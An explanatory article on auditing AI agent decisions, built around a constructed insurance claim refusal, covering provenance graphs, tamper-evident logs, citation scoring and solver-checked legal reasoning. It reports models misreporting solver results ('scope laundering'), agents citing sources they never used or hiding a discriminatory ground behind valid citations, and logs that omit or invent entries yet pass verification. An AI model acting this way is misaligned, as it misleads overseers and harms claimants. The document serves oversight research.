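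Nine types of link connect these items and steps. They fall into four families according to the kind of evidence that establishes them.

| Family | Links | How to establish a link |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | supports, contradicts, invalidates | Compare the two contents. "Invalidates" also requires a later source with enough authority |
| Content derivation | derives from | Check whether one text is a copy, summary or other transformation of the other |
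| Causal dependence | triggers, depends on | Remove or change the source and run the system again |
| Procedural dependence | used, generated, updated | Read what the software logged |

The graph has two kinds of causal link. A source triggered a step if the step would not have happened without it. A step depends on a source if, without the source, the step would still have happened but with different arguments. The graph has no link for "came after", since the order of steps alone proves little about cause.

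The weight a link deserves also depends on its origin. The software records instrumented links as it runs, so anyone with the log can check them. A person or a model adds inferred links afterwards, and their quality depends on who or what made them, the method and the standard of proof agreed beforehand. Declared links are the agent's own assertions, such as a citation in a letter or a link stated in its written reasoning. They are the weakest because an agent can cite a document that it never used.

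Logs cannot establish influence, however detailed they are, so "depends on" links are always inferred. Wang and colleagues therefore advise a company with a limited budget to log at the step level and spend the rest on being able to rerun the system and on a written procedure for judging support. An engineer might understandably do the opposite, because extra logging is cheaper to switch on.

In the insurance case, suppose the software emitted these links:

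- The retriever used P, N and M, and generated the summary S.
- The clinical reviewer used S and generated a report.
- The policy reviewer used P, S and M, and generated a report that gives three weeks.
- The decision writer used both reports and generated the letter.

A reader of the documents could then infer that S derives partly from M, that P supports the letter's statement of the six-week requirement, and that N contradicts both S and the letter on the number of weeks completed. N doesn't contradict M, because they concern different patients. The letter lists both P and N as support, but only P supports it.

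In the graph, instrumented links lead from M, through the policy reviewer's report, to the letter. Wang and colleagues turn such a path into a "candidate" link, which means that M could have contributed content to the letter, but nothing so far establishes that the refusal depends on M. A computer can find these paths without judging meaning, so a regulator could ask for every letter that another patient's memory item might have reached. If the log is complete, the number of letters actually affected can't exceed the number found this way, and it could be much lower.

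Wang and colleagues report three gaps in the work they surveyed. Few systems both record detailed provenance and use it for several purposes, such as checking claims, auditing and repairing errors. None of the 25 benchmarks in their catalogue tests a complete chain from the evidence, through tools and memory, to the answer and any repair. The third gap is the lack of reported tamper-evident logs.

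The corpus of 71 works contains 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and 3 standards or specifications. The team found them by following citations from 15 starting works, and no second person independently checked the coding, so the tables may omit existing systems. The most serious gap for a court is the lack of a benchmark, because an expert who presents a provenance graph under Rule 702 may have to give an error rate, and no standard test exists to provide one.

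### Formats for the record

The claimant's expert will want the record in a format their own tools can read. One candidate is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013 for describing where data came from. It has three basic classes: entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). Wang and colleagues took "used", "generated" and "derives from" unchanged from PROV, and gave four of its other relations stricter meanings. They had to add "supports" and "contradicts" because PROV describes how something was produced and doesn't compare contents. A standard PROV file could show how the letter was produced, but not that N contradicts it.

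OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software, divides a run into timed operations called spans, which can contain other spans. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that OpenTelemetry now defines conventions for model calls and agents, and that companies have begun to adopt them. Nested spans show which agent called which tool. They would help the insurer collect its log, but somebody would still have to add the links about meaning and influence.

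*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover AI agents. Its software wraps each model call and saves the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature. The researchers demonstrated it on a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which an agent chooses the settings for each layer based partly on its earlier choices. One bad decision can therefore spoil later layers, and the provenance graph lets engineers trace a fault back to the prompt and data behind it.

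The insurer has a similar problem with M, but this was a preliminary trial, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The software also recorded only each agent's name and identifier, although the format allows more detail. When a tool's run relies on a model's response, PROV-AGENT connects the two with PROV's "was informed by" link. This records that information passed between them, but doesn't show that the result would have been different without the response.

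Official standards are nearly finished. According to Zhao, in September 2026 an international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a draft on agent identity that requires tamper-evident audit records. The seven fields the draft requires at minimum include the action requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log that met only this minimum might record that an agent sent a refusal but not what the refusal said.

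### Making changes detectable

Most methods of protecting a log start with a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text except by guessing. In a hash chain, the calculation for each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

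Here eₙ is the text of entry n, hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, and H is the hash function. The first entry has no previous hash. The insurer's log might contain the following three entries, with invented three-character hashes in place of the usual 64 characters.

| Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy reviewer received P | none | 5a2 |
| 2. Policy reviewer received M | 5a2 | c81 |
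| 3. Policy reviewer reported three weeks | c81 | 09e |

Suppose an employee changes M to N in entry 2. The entry's hash becomes, say, f37, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, c81, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. The employee can hide it by writing f37 into entry 3 as the previous hash. That changes entry 3's own hash from 09e to, say, 6bd. In a longer log, every later entry would need the same repair, which a computer can do quickly. A hash chain alone therefore reveals an edit only if the later entries have not all been repaired. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a chained log of agents' permissions, acknowledges the same limit for anyone who can rewrite the whole table.

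With digital signatures, the software signs each hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An employee without the secret key can't produce valid signatures for rewritten entries. But the insurer holds the key, so its signature can't assure the claimant that the insurer hasn't altered the log.

The insurer needs an outside party for that. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard, it can send the latest hash, 09e, to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed statement that the hash existed at that time. The authority never sees the log. If the insurer rewrites the chain a year later, any timestamp it gets for the new hash, 6bd, will show the later date. A public log that accepts new entries and never removes old ones can serve the same purpose. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that outsiders still have to trust the organisation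 if it runs such a log itself.

In practice, a company would combine many entries into one hash before sending it out. The usual method, a Merkle tree, hashes the entries in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. The insurer can then prove that an entry belonged to the batch without disclosing the other entries, which is important when those entries concern other patients.

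An outside timestamp proves that the log existed in a given form by a given time. It can't expose changes the insurer made before sending the hash, so a shorter interval between timestamps leaves less time to alter the log undetected. *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (Yamakawa, 2026) proposes a common format with three levels of protection. The lowest, Bronze, requires hash chains and signatures. Silver adds a daily outside timestamp, and Gold makes it hourly.

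This proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing. Its February 2026 version, intended only for "Experimental" status, expired on 28 August 2026. The only implementation it lists is a product of AILEX, the company behind the draft. That product met the Bronze level and had some Silver features, but it lacked outside timestamps, the protection that a sceptical claimant would most want.

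### Entries that nobody wrote

These devices protect entries only after the software has written them. If the software never records that the policy reviewer received M, the chain is still intact, the signatures are still valid and the timestamps still match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design that combines hash chains with outside anchoring, states that completeness is not one of its goals.

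Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the records of a coding agent called aider, then made the program write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep their own append-only log, and the other 13 keep no such log.

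Yamakawa's draft tries to catch missing entries by counting. Every attempt must have exactly one outcome:

attempts = successes + refusals + errors

If the insurer deletes the entry showing that the memory store returned M but leaves the request for it, the totals no longer match. The insurer can avoid this mismatch by deleting both entries before the next timestamp. The draft calls the rule a "mathematical guarantee" against selective logging, which is too strong because, according to its security section, an insider could suppress events before the timestamp or invent errors to balance the count.

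Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal alterations either. Dai and colleagues made one small change in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people whether each record had been altered. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the clean ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones. The researchers made the changes hard to spot, so readers might do better with more obvious ones.

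The researchers kept a second record, outside the agent's own software, of everything that passed between that software and the model. Comparing it with the agent's log exposed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. They had fixed the rules for the comparison before those runs. The runs were coding tasks in the researchers' own test environment, so the exact figures may not carry over to an insurer. The method should still work there, because comparing the log with a separate record reveals what the log omits.

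The insurer's model provider may already hold such a second record, because it received M when the policy reviewer's software sent M to the model. In the same set of runs, Dai and colleagues found that the provider's stored copy of every call matched their ledger byte for byte. Under zero data retention, which federal prosecutors may now ask about, the provider would have no copy against which to check the insurer's log.

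Other outside services can keep records. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that each service an agent contacts sign a receipt for the request. A receipt is good evidence that the service received a request, but a missing receipt is ambiguous, since the agent may have done nothing or used a service that doesn't issue receipts.

How complete a record must be depends on what a party is trying to prove. Zhao shows formally that one authenticated violation can refute a claim about all of an agent's actions, while supporting the claim requires evidence that would have revealed any violation. Suppose the insurer says that its agents considered only the claimant's own papers. The claimant can refute this with one genuine entry showing that M reached the policy reviewer. To support its claim, the insurer needs a record of everything the agents received, and its own log can't establish that no entry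 is missing.

Zhao's proof assumes that a company may leave actions out of its records but never invents them. The altered version of aider shows that software can do both. Still, the insurer has no obvious reason to invent an entry about M, because such an entry would harm its own case.

### Reasoning that the provider withholds

OpenAI and Anthropic return summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the raw text. A second record of the traffic wouldn't help, because it would contain the same summaries. The insurer should save whatever it receives and label it accurately. A lawyer might take a summary labeled "reasoning" for the model's own words. If the provider also returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, the insurer should keep that too. The insurer can't read it, but it can't ask the provider to decrypt a copy it has deleted.

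The loss is limited, because even the raw reasoning would give only declared links, and a log without it can still show which documents each agent received and support a rerun. But the claimant's expert can't compare the model's full written reasons with its behaviour.

### Keeping records and deleting them

The insurer also has to decide how long to keep these records. Yamakawa's draft proposes six months at the Bronze level, two years at Silver and five at Gold. For legal AI, it proposes three years at Silver and ten at Gold. Six months is also the minimum in the EU AI Act, and it is short for a coverage dispute.

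A legal hold suspends deletion when a dispute or investigation begins, or when the company can reasonably expect one. In the draft, the hold becomes a log entry. For the insurer, an appeal against the refusal would be a sensible trigger. The hold would have to cover the memory store as well as the log, since a routine clean-up could otherwise delete M. It should also cover any copies that the insurer can ask the provider to preserve.

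But M contains another patient's medical information, and that patient may have a right to have it deleted. Deleting the whole entry would break the hash chain. Both Yamakawa and *aiAuthZ* avoid this by encrypting the sensitive content and later destroying the means of reading it. The chain remains valid because it covers only hashes of the content. Anyone can still verify that the policy reviewer received an item with a particular hash at a particular time.

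Hashing a short memory item may not conceal its contents. An item that says "three weeks of physiotherapy" has few plausible variants, so someone could hash each one and look for a match. Yamakawa's draft prevents this for short values such as case numbers and names by requiring a calculation that includes a secret key. Short memory items would need the same protection.

For longer content, the draft describes three stages. The company first keeps everything encrypted. It then deletes the original but leaves a recovery key with an independent custodian, so that a court can order the content restored from encrypted backups. In the last stage, it keeps only the hashes. The company can't move to the next stage during a legal hold. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed for legal claims, which might let the insurer keep M while the dispute continues, though the draft rightly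 leaves that question to lawyers.

### What a rerun needs

To rerun the claim rather than just read its record, the expert needs the saved inputs, the instructions and code of all four agents, and the contents of the memory store as they were at the time. The expert also needs access to the same model version. If the insurer rents its models, the provider may have retired that version, and a log cannot restore it. An insurer that runs a model with published weights can keep a copy.

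The expert then has to decide how to handle the agents' tool calls. Repeating a live database query could return different records from those the agents originally saw, so it is usually better to supply the saved results. But the log only contains results for queries made in the original run. Without M, the policy reviewer might query the clinic's system for the treatment dates, which no agent requested originally. A preserved copy of the database would let the expert supply results for new queries like this one.

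The rerun also has to begin with the retriever. If the expert removes M from the policy reviewer's input but supplies the saved summary S, that summary reintroduces the figure of three weeks.

Recreating the original conditions perfectly may still not reproduce the original letter. Souza and colleagues describe agent workflows as non-deterministic, and the judge in *Weber* encountered the same problem with Copilot. Models normally generate each word with some randomness. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of it, but small differences in how the provider's computers round numbers can still change a word and all the text after it.

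One rerun without M that ended in approval would therefore prove little, because the system might sometimes approve the claim with M too. The expert would have to run both versions many times and compare how often each ends in refusal. If the insurer has destroyed the content of M, the expert can still run the claim without it, but can compare the results only with the original refusal.

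## Checking that the evidence supports the conclusion

The claimant's lawyer can check the decision against its sources without rerunning the insurer's models. The check requires only the refusal letter, the policy clause P and the clinic's note N. The lawyer compares each factual claim with the source cited for it, then asks whether the conclusion follows from the facts under the rule.

### Splitting the letter into claims

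The factual comparison has three steps:

1. Split the text into claims that each assert a single thing.
2. Match each claim to the passage cited for it.
3. Judge whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or is silent about it. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage has to accept the claim too.

The letter in the constructed case contains three claims.

| Claim | Cited source | Result |
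|---|---|---|
| The policy requires six weeks of physiotherapy before surgery | P | P entails it |
| The claimant completed three weeks | N | N contradicts it, because it records eight |
| The claimant has not met the condition | None | No source to check |

Splitting can remove context a claim needs. Suppose the letter had cited M, the other patient's memory item, instead of N. A reviewer who compared only the words "three weeks completed" with M would find that M supports them. The reviewer would catch the error only if the claim named the claimant and they checked whose treatment M describes.

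Matching citations to claims is difficult when a writer puts all the citations at the end of a paragraph. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) presents a parser that applies such a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. Models often do cite this way, but if the insurer's letter listed P and N at the end, the parser would attach both to all three claims.

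The reviewer should read the copy of each source saved in the log. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used saved copies instead of downloading the web pages again, which also avoided problems with paywalls.

A source may entail a claim and still be the wrong one to rely on. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for how it is used. A genuine clinic note could entail "eight weeks completed" but be inadequate because the physiotherapy was for the other knee.

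### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually report the results of such checks as two scores. The standard definitions come from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced ALCE, the first benchmark for scoring a model's citations automatically.

Citation recall measures how much of a text its citations fully support. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, read together, entail it, and 0 otherwise. The text's recall is the average of its statements' scores.

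Citation precision measures what share of the citations are useful. A citation scores 1 if its statement scored 1 for recall and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement on its own and the remaining citations still do. The precision of the text is the average score of its citations.

For the refusal letter, the calculation is:

recall = (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 1/3

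precision = (1 + 0) / 2 = 1/2

The scores were designed to compare systems over many answers, and they can mislead when applied to one decision. A source that contradicts a claim scores zero, the same as one that doesn't address it, although the contradiction in N may win the claimant's case. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores full support as 1, partial support as 0 and no support as −1, which still gives both kinds of source the same score. It also scores only claims paired with a source, so it would leave out the letter's uncited conclusion, and the other two claims would average zero.

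The scores also depend on how the reviewer splits the text. ALCE splits it into sentences. If the letter put the six weeks and the three weeks into one sentence that cited both P and N, the false half would make the whole sentence count as unsupported, and recall and precision would both fall to zero. An expert who plans to present such scores should choose the splitting rule before seeing the letter.

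A higher score doesn't mean a better decision, either. Suppose the insurer corrects "three weeks" to "eight weeks" but still refuses to pay. Recall rises to 2/3 and precision to 1, but the letter no longer makes sense.

### How often citations hold up

In 2023, about half of the best models' answers to one of ALCE's three sets of questions lacked full support. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later and much larger test in medicine. Its system, SourceCheckup, generates medical questions, collects a model's answers and sources, splits each answer into statements and checks every statement against the sources cited for it. The test covered 800 questions, seven models and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers lacked full support, and some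 sources contradicted the answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

Invented sources used to be a large part of the problem. In an earlier SourceCheckup study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), models without web access gave working web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time. Searching the web largely solves this, but a real page can still fail to support the claim. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents in 2026. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported the facts cited to them only 39% to 77% of the time. A lawyer who clicks on a few links to see whether they look right could easily miss the unsupported claims.

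More searching made the models' citations less reliable. The share of GPT-5.4's cited facts that held up fell from about 79% with two tool calls to 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts from different sources when they have to combine many of them. If so, agents that read a handful of documents per insurance claim should do better than a research agent that reads hundreds. But this is a guess, because the experiment covered only web research and excluded company systems that cite internal files.

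Hirsch and colleagues measured citation recall in three open-source multi-agent research systems and found scores of 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%. The lowest-scoring system ran on a small model and often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

Other benchmarks give much higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Citation accuracy measures only whether a cited page supports its claim, whereas recall also penalizes claims that lack a needed citation. The same paper cites a benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search service Perplexity, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. That benchmark's marking schemes for law and medicine had the heaviest penalties.

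An experiment by Hirsch and colleagues suggests an easy improvement for the insurer. In the best of the three systems, they gave the final writer excerpts from the sources instead of other agents' notes. On a set of 50 questions, precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. The standard errors on recall were about four points, so some or all of that gain could be due to chance. In the constructed case, the same change would give the decision writer the clinic's "eight weeks", whereas otherwise it may receive only the other agents' reports.

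None of these experiments tested an insurer's claims system or the specialist research tools sold to lawyers. They show that unsupported citations are common enough to be worth checking for, but an expert who has to state this insurer's error rate would need to check a sample of the insurer's letters.

### How far to trust an automated judge

These studies used a language model to judge whether each source supported its claim, because 58,000 pairs are too many to read by hand. In the 2024 SourceCheckup study, the automated judgments agreed with the consensus of three US physicians 88% of the time.

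Hirsch and colleagues gave their judge the harder task of detecting an error and classifying it, for example as a claim with no basis in the agent's input or a claim with incomplete citations. On 50 sentences, the judge chose the same label as the human annotators 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62. Two humans working separately reached 0.71, so people also disagreed fairly often.

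Onweller and colleagues adjusted their fact-checking judge after a manual review of 50 to 100 judgments, but they give no figure for its agreement with people. They gave their relevance judge only 5,000 characters of each source, a limit that could make a judge miss a clause deep inside an insurance policy.

With error rates like these, an automated judge is useful for screening. A regulator could run it over every refusal letter an insurer sent last year and have people read the ones it flags, though it would miss some bad letters. In a dispute over one letter with two short sources, a person should just read them.

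### Grading the legal reasoning

An agent can cite every fact correctly and still overlook the issue that decides the case. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, built a test called LEGIT from 24,406 judgments by Korean district courts. They had a language model convert each judgment into a tree. The top of the tree states what the plaintiff wants, and the branches below it give the issues the court had to resolve, each with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion. They inspected and corrected the 300 trees in the test set themselves.

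In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sued for payment after a death. They had to show that a sudden, fortuitous and external accident caused the death. Whether the accident was external depended on whether the person had choked or had collapsed from an existing condition. OpenAI's o3 model accepted choking as the cause because of a misleading paramedic report. Another model never addressed the three requirements for an accident separately.

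LEGIT gives a model's reasoning up to ten points:

- 5 points if the final order matches the court's;
- up to 2 points for mentioning the issues that the court addressed;
- up to 3 points for resolving those issues as the court did.

Suppose a court decides whether the policy requires six weeks of physiotherapy and whether the claimant completed them, then orders the insurer to pay for the knee surgery. The refusal letter would score 3.5 out of 10, with nothing for the order, 2 points for addressing both issues and 1.5 for getting one of them right.

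The scheme is clear enough for lawyers to apply consistently. Two independent groups of Korean lawyers marked answers to 44 problems and reached 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67. GPT and Gemini models used as judges scored between 0.62 and 0.74 against the lawyers, and a small open model scored only 0.20. Lee and colleagues found that one Gemini model was more lenient than the lawyers, mainly because it treated similar legal concepts as the same. This error is worrying in a judge of legal reasoning because many cases depend on such distinctions.

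GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 12 models tested, at 5.71 out of 10. Newer models have replaced all of them, so the marking scheme is now more useful than the scores. The scheme compares answers with a court's judgment, so nobody can use it on undecided claims. It also covers only cases in which the law leaves the judge no discretion over the final order. An insurer could still use it to measure how often its agents make mistakes on disputes that courts have already decided.

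### Having a solver draw the conclusion

When a rule is precise enough, a computer can check the legal step exactly. The usual tool is an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true. To test a conclusion, the user gives the solver the rule, the facts and the opposite of the conclusion. If these can't all be true, the conclusion follows from the rule and the facts.

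Let W be the number of weeks of physiotherapy the claimant completed. Clause P then becomes:

W < 6 → refuse

| Input besides P | Can "pay" be true? | Can "refuse" be true? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 3 | No | Yes | Refusal |
| W = 8 | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| W = 8, no other ground for refusal exists, and the insurer must pay if W ≥ 6 and no such ground exists | Yes | No | Payment |

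With three weeks, the solver derives the refusal. The proof is valid, but one of its premises is false, so a solver can't replace the check of the letter against N.

With eight weeks, the solver can derive neither result. P sets out when the insurer may refuse to pay, but it doesn't require payment to everyone who completes six weeks. Somebody has to add the rest of the coverage rule and the assumption that no other exclusion applies, both of which a human reader would probably supply without noticing.

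*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* applies this idea to Chinese criminal law with a system named L4M in the paper's first version and L4L in later work. Language models translate the statutes into logic in advance. For each case, a prosecution agent and a defence agent separately extract the facts and propose the statutes that apply. Another agent converts their output into formulas, each tagged with the agent it came from, and a solver called Z3 checks the formulas for conflicts. If there is a conflict, Z3 returns the smallest set of formulas that can't all be true, and the agent responsible revises its part, for up to three rounds. A final agent writes the verdict.

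In the insurance case, an agent for the claimant might extract eight weeks from N, while an agent for the insurer might extract three weeks from the summary S. Z3 would report the conflict and identify the two formulas. The insurer would then have known that its papers were inconsistent before it sent the letter.

The paper works through the case of Gong Qiang, a repeat offender who had sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets of another drug for 1,000 yuan. The Z3 solver checked the sentencing rules from the most severe down. The first three didn't fit the facts, and the fourth allowed up to three years in prison. The system chose two years and a fine of 10,000 yuan, whereas the court had imposed one year and two months and a fine of 11,000 yuan. The logic could establish only the range, not the right sentence within it.

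On a sample from 11,200 cases, the system was better than general models at identifying the specific offence provisions. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and wrongly included provisions, was 0.75, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o. When it was given the correct statutes, its sentences were off by an average of 12.1 months, compared with 14.9 for the next-best model. When it had to find the statutes itself, its average error was 17.3 months, slightly worse than Claude 4 Sonnet's 16.0 without any solver. Removing the Z3 solver from the system increased the error to 25.3 months. The solver therefore helped considerably, but it couldn't compensate for applying the wrong statutes.

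*On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) tests a related design on US tax law. Agents turn the statute into a fixed vocabulary, a set of logical rules and a program that calculates the tax. Other agents then express the facts of a case in that vocabulary, a solver applies the rules to them, and the program calculates the amount. In one example, the solver concludes from a husband's death and a child living at home that a woman counts as a surviving spouse, which determines her tax rates. A lawyer can inspect that step separately from the arithmetic.

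On 96 cases, models without built-in reasoning averaged 76.4% with this system, compared with 58.3% when they wrote their own code for each case and 18.8% when they answered directly. DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 accounted for most of the gain over writing code. Both reasoning models did worse with the system than with their own code, with o4-mini falling from 93.8% to 87.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 96.9% to 77.1%. Since strong models now reason by default, the better argument for this design is that people can inspect its steps, though using it may reduce accuracy.

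The test also counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the right amount. On the surviving spouse's bill of about $62,000, that allows an error of up to about $6,200, which neither she nor the tax authority would accept.

### How errors get back in

A solver's proof is reliable only if the translation from ordinary language into formulas is accurate. Sadowski and Chudziak found cases in which the vocabulary had no term for itemized deductions, so the system left them out and overstated the tax. In other cases, an agent recorded that two people were married and filing jointly but not that they were married to each other, and the program failed to combine their incomes. The insurer's system could fail in the same way if its vocabulary had a term for weeks of physiotherapy but none for a doctor's exemption.

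An agent can also extract a fact that isn't in the source. LexGuard, a system described in *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), reduces this risk by linking every extracted fact to the text that supports it. If the insurer's agents had to point to the words in N that gave three weeks, they would find none. They could still point to the summary S, so the rule would have to require links to original documents.

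Contracts are harder to translate into logic than they look. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026) relabels examples from a collection of real non-disclosure agreements. The new labels record whether a statement strictly follows from a clause, whereas the original ones recorded whether the clause supported the statement on an ordinary legal reading. The label changed from "entailment" to "neutral" in 71 examples. For instance, one clause let the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party had disclosed it. It doesn't strictly follow that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state that purpose. Most lawyers would overlook this gap. Two trained annotators applying the strict definitions agreed on 81% of the labels.

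When five language models translated these contracts, they sometimes filled such gaps with invented rules, and a proof that relies on an invented rule looks just like any other proof. For example, when asked about a clause on returning materials, one model added permissions and surviving obligations that the clause didn't contain.

The most serious finding for anyone who relies on logs is that models told to run the solver and report its answer often misreported it. They said that a conclusion followed, or that the contract contradicted it, when running the solver gave "neutral". *Know Your Limits* calls this "scope laundering" and found it in 15.3% of cases for the best of the five models and 52.5% for the worst (28.6% if invalid code is excluded). The models' answers were also more accurate than the real solver's, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect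 a problem.

An insurer that uses a solver should therefore have its software save the formulas and Z3's own output. An agent's message that "the solver confirmed the refusal" is only a declared link, so the claimant's expert should rerun the formulas, which takes seconds.

Some legal terms cannot be translated into formal logic. *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) discusses words such as "reasonable" and "fair", which legislators leave imprecise so that courts can decide case by case. Contracts contain such words too. If P required "a reasonable course of physiotherapy" instead of six weeks, a person or a model would have to decide outside the logic whether eight weeks was reasonable, and the formula would take that decision as an input. The solver would then confirm only the rest of the argument, which is the easy part.

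Missing evidence causes a different problem. If the clinic had lost its records, W would be unknown and the solver would return "neither". A judge must still decide, using rules about which side must prove what. Linna and Linna point out that these rules are complex and often unwritten, and that a system that ignores them bypasses an important part of procedural justice.

*Know Your Limits* proposes that when the answer is "neutral", the solver could look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the matter, and a lawyer would then decide whether to accept them. For the claimant with eight weeks, the lawyer would decide whether the policy promises payment once the conditions are met, and whether any other exclusion applies.

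### Whether sound reasons are enough

If the facts are correct and the conclusion follows from them, it may seem unnecessary to ask how the agents reached it. *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures* (Bowers and Ludäscher) defends a version of this view, arguing that people should trust an AI system's result because they can verify the evidence for it independently, whatever the model's reasoning was. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish how someone arrives at an idea from what justifies it.

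In their clearest example, an AI system asserts that 474,397,531 is prime and supplies a certificate, which includes the fact that the number minus one equals 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³. Anyone can check the certificate with elementary arithmetic, and a valid certificate proves the number is prime even if the system found it by luck.

Law has no certificates of that kind, so for legal questions Bowers and Ludäscher use a map of the arguments. From four briefs in a US Supreme Court case about disability access to hotels, the AI system extracted 40 arguments and 92 links showing which arguments attack or support which others. It also wrote a program to verify the map. The program confirms that each link connects two arguments on the list, but not that the arguments really conflict. It also reports that the order of the arguments is consistent with the filing dates, but the printed code never compares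 the dates. They acknowledge that an expert has to confirm the legal accuracy.

Their view still has considerable merit. Models' accounts of their own reasoning are often unreliable, so a check that doesn't depend on those accounts is valuable. Such a check also suits the claimant's basic contract claim, which doesn't depend on why the agents refused.

The view fails when whether a decision is lawful depends on its ground as well as its result. Suppose another claimant's clinic note really does show three weeks. The insurer allows its agents to waive the six-week rule when a surgeon advises against delay, as this claimant's surgeon has. The agents usually waive the rule in such cases, but they refuse this claimant because the address suggests that the claimant belongs to a particular ethnic group. The letter states that the policy requires six weeks, that the claimant completed three, and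 that the condition is therefore not met. Each claim has a correct citation, so recall and precision are both 1, and a solver derives the refusal from P. The refusal is still unlawful if the law forbids ethnic discrimination in insurance.

A defender of the view could reply that the insurer should have to justify the decision on the waiver too. That would help, because the insurer could no longer leave it out of the letter. But when a rule gives the decision-maker a choice, there are usually respectable reasons for either answer. The agents could write that the surgeon's advice was too brief, and a reviewer who saw only this file might find that reason sound. To expose the discrimination, someone would have to compare many files or rerun the claim with a different address.

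Courts don't assess human judges by their stated reasons alone, either. Linna and Linna list both impartiality and decisions that others can scrutinize as requirements of judging, and a well-argued judgment doesn't excuse a judge who had a stake in the outcome. Some laws also require a company to state its actual reasons, so a sound reason invented afterwards would not satisfy them.

A hidden ground can matter even when the result is right. Suppose M had given eight weeks instead of three, and the agents had approved the surgery because of M but cited N. The letter would pass every check, and the claimant would have no complaint. But the insurer would still be using other people's medical files to decide claims, which could lead it to wrongly deny the next one.

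## Testing whether the written reasoning explains the decision

A refusal letter can leave out the real ground for a decision, such as the claimant's address. The obvious place to look for it is the reasoning the agents wrote before the letter. The insurer in the constructed case rents its models and receives only summaries of this reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, 2026) point out that such summaries can drop a model's hesitations and self-corrections and make its reasoning look more coherent than it was. Suppose instead that the insurer runs a model with published weights and has logged the full reasoning. The policy reviewer wrote: "Clause P requires six weeks of physiotherapy. The clinic's records show three. Three is less than six, so the condition is not met. Recommend refusal."

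This text is faithful if it describes what produced the recommendation. If it doesn't, it is little more useful as evidence than the letter.

### Four conditions

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a chain of thought to count as a faithful explanation:

- Causal relevance: each step has to make a difference. Suppose someone changes "three" to "eight" in the reviewer's text and lets the model continue. If it still recommends refusal, that step was idle.
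- Causal dependence: the conclusion has to rest on the reasoning. An agent that refused every operation above a certain price could write correct sentences about physiotherapy that had nothing to do with the outcome.
- Completeness: the reasoning has to disclose every critical factor, though not every internal calculation. If the memory item M supplied the three weeks, the reviewer's text fails this condition, because it never mentions M.
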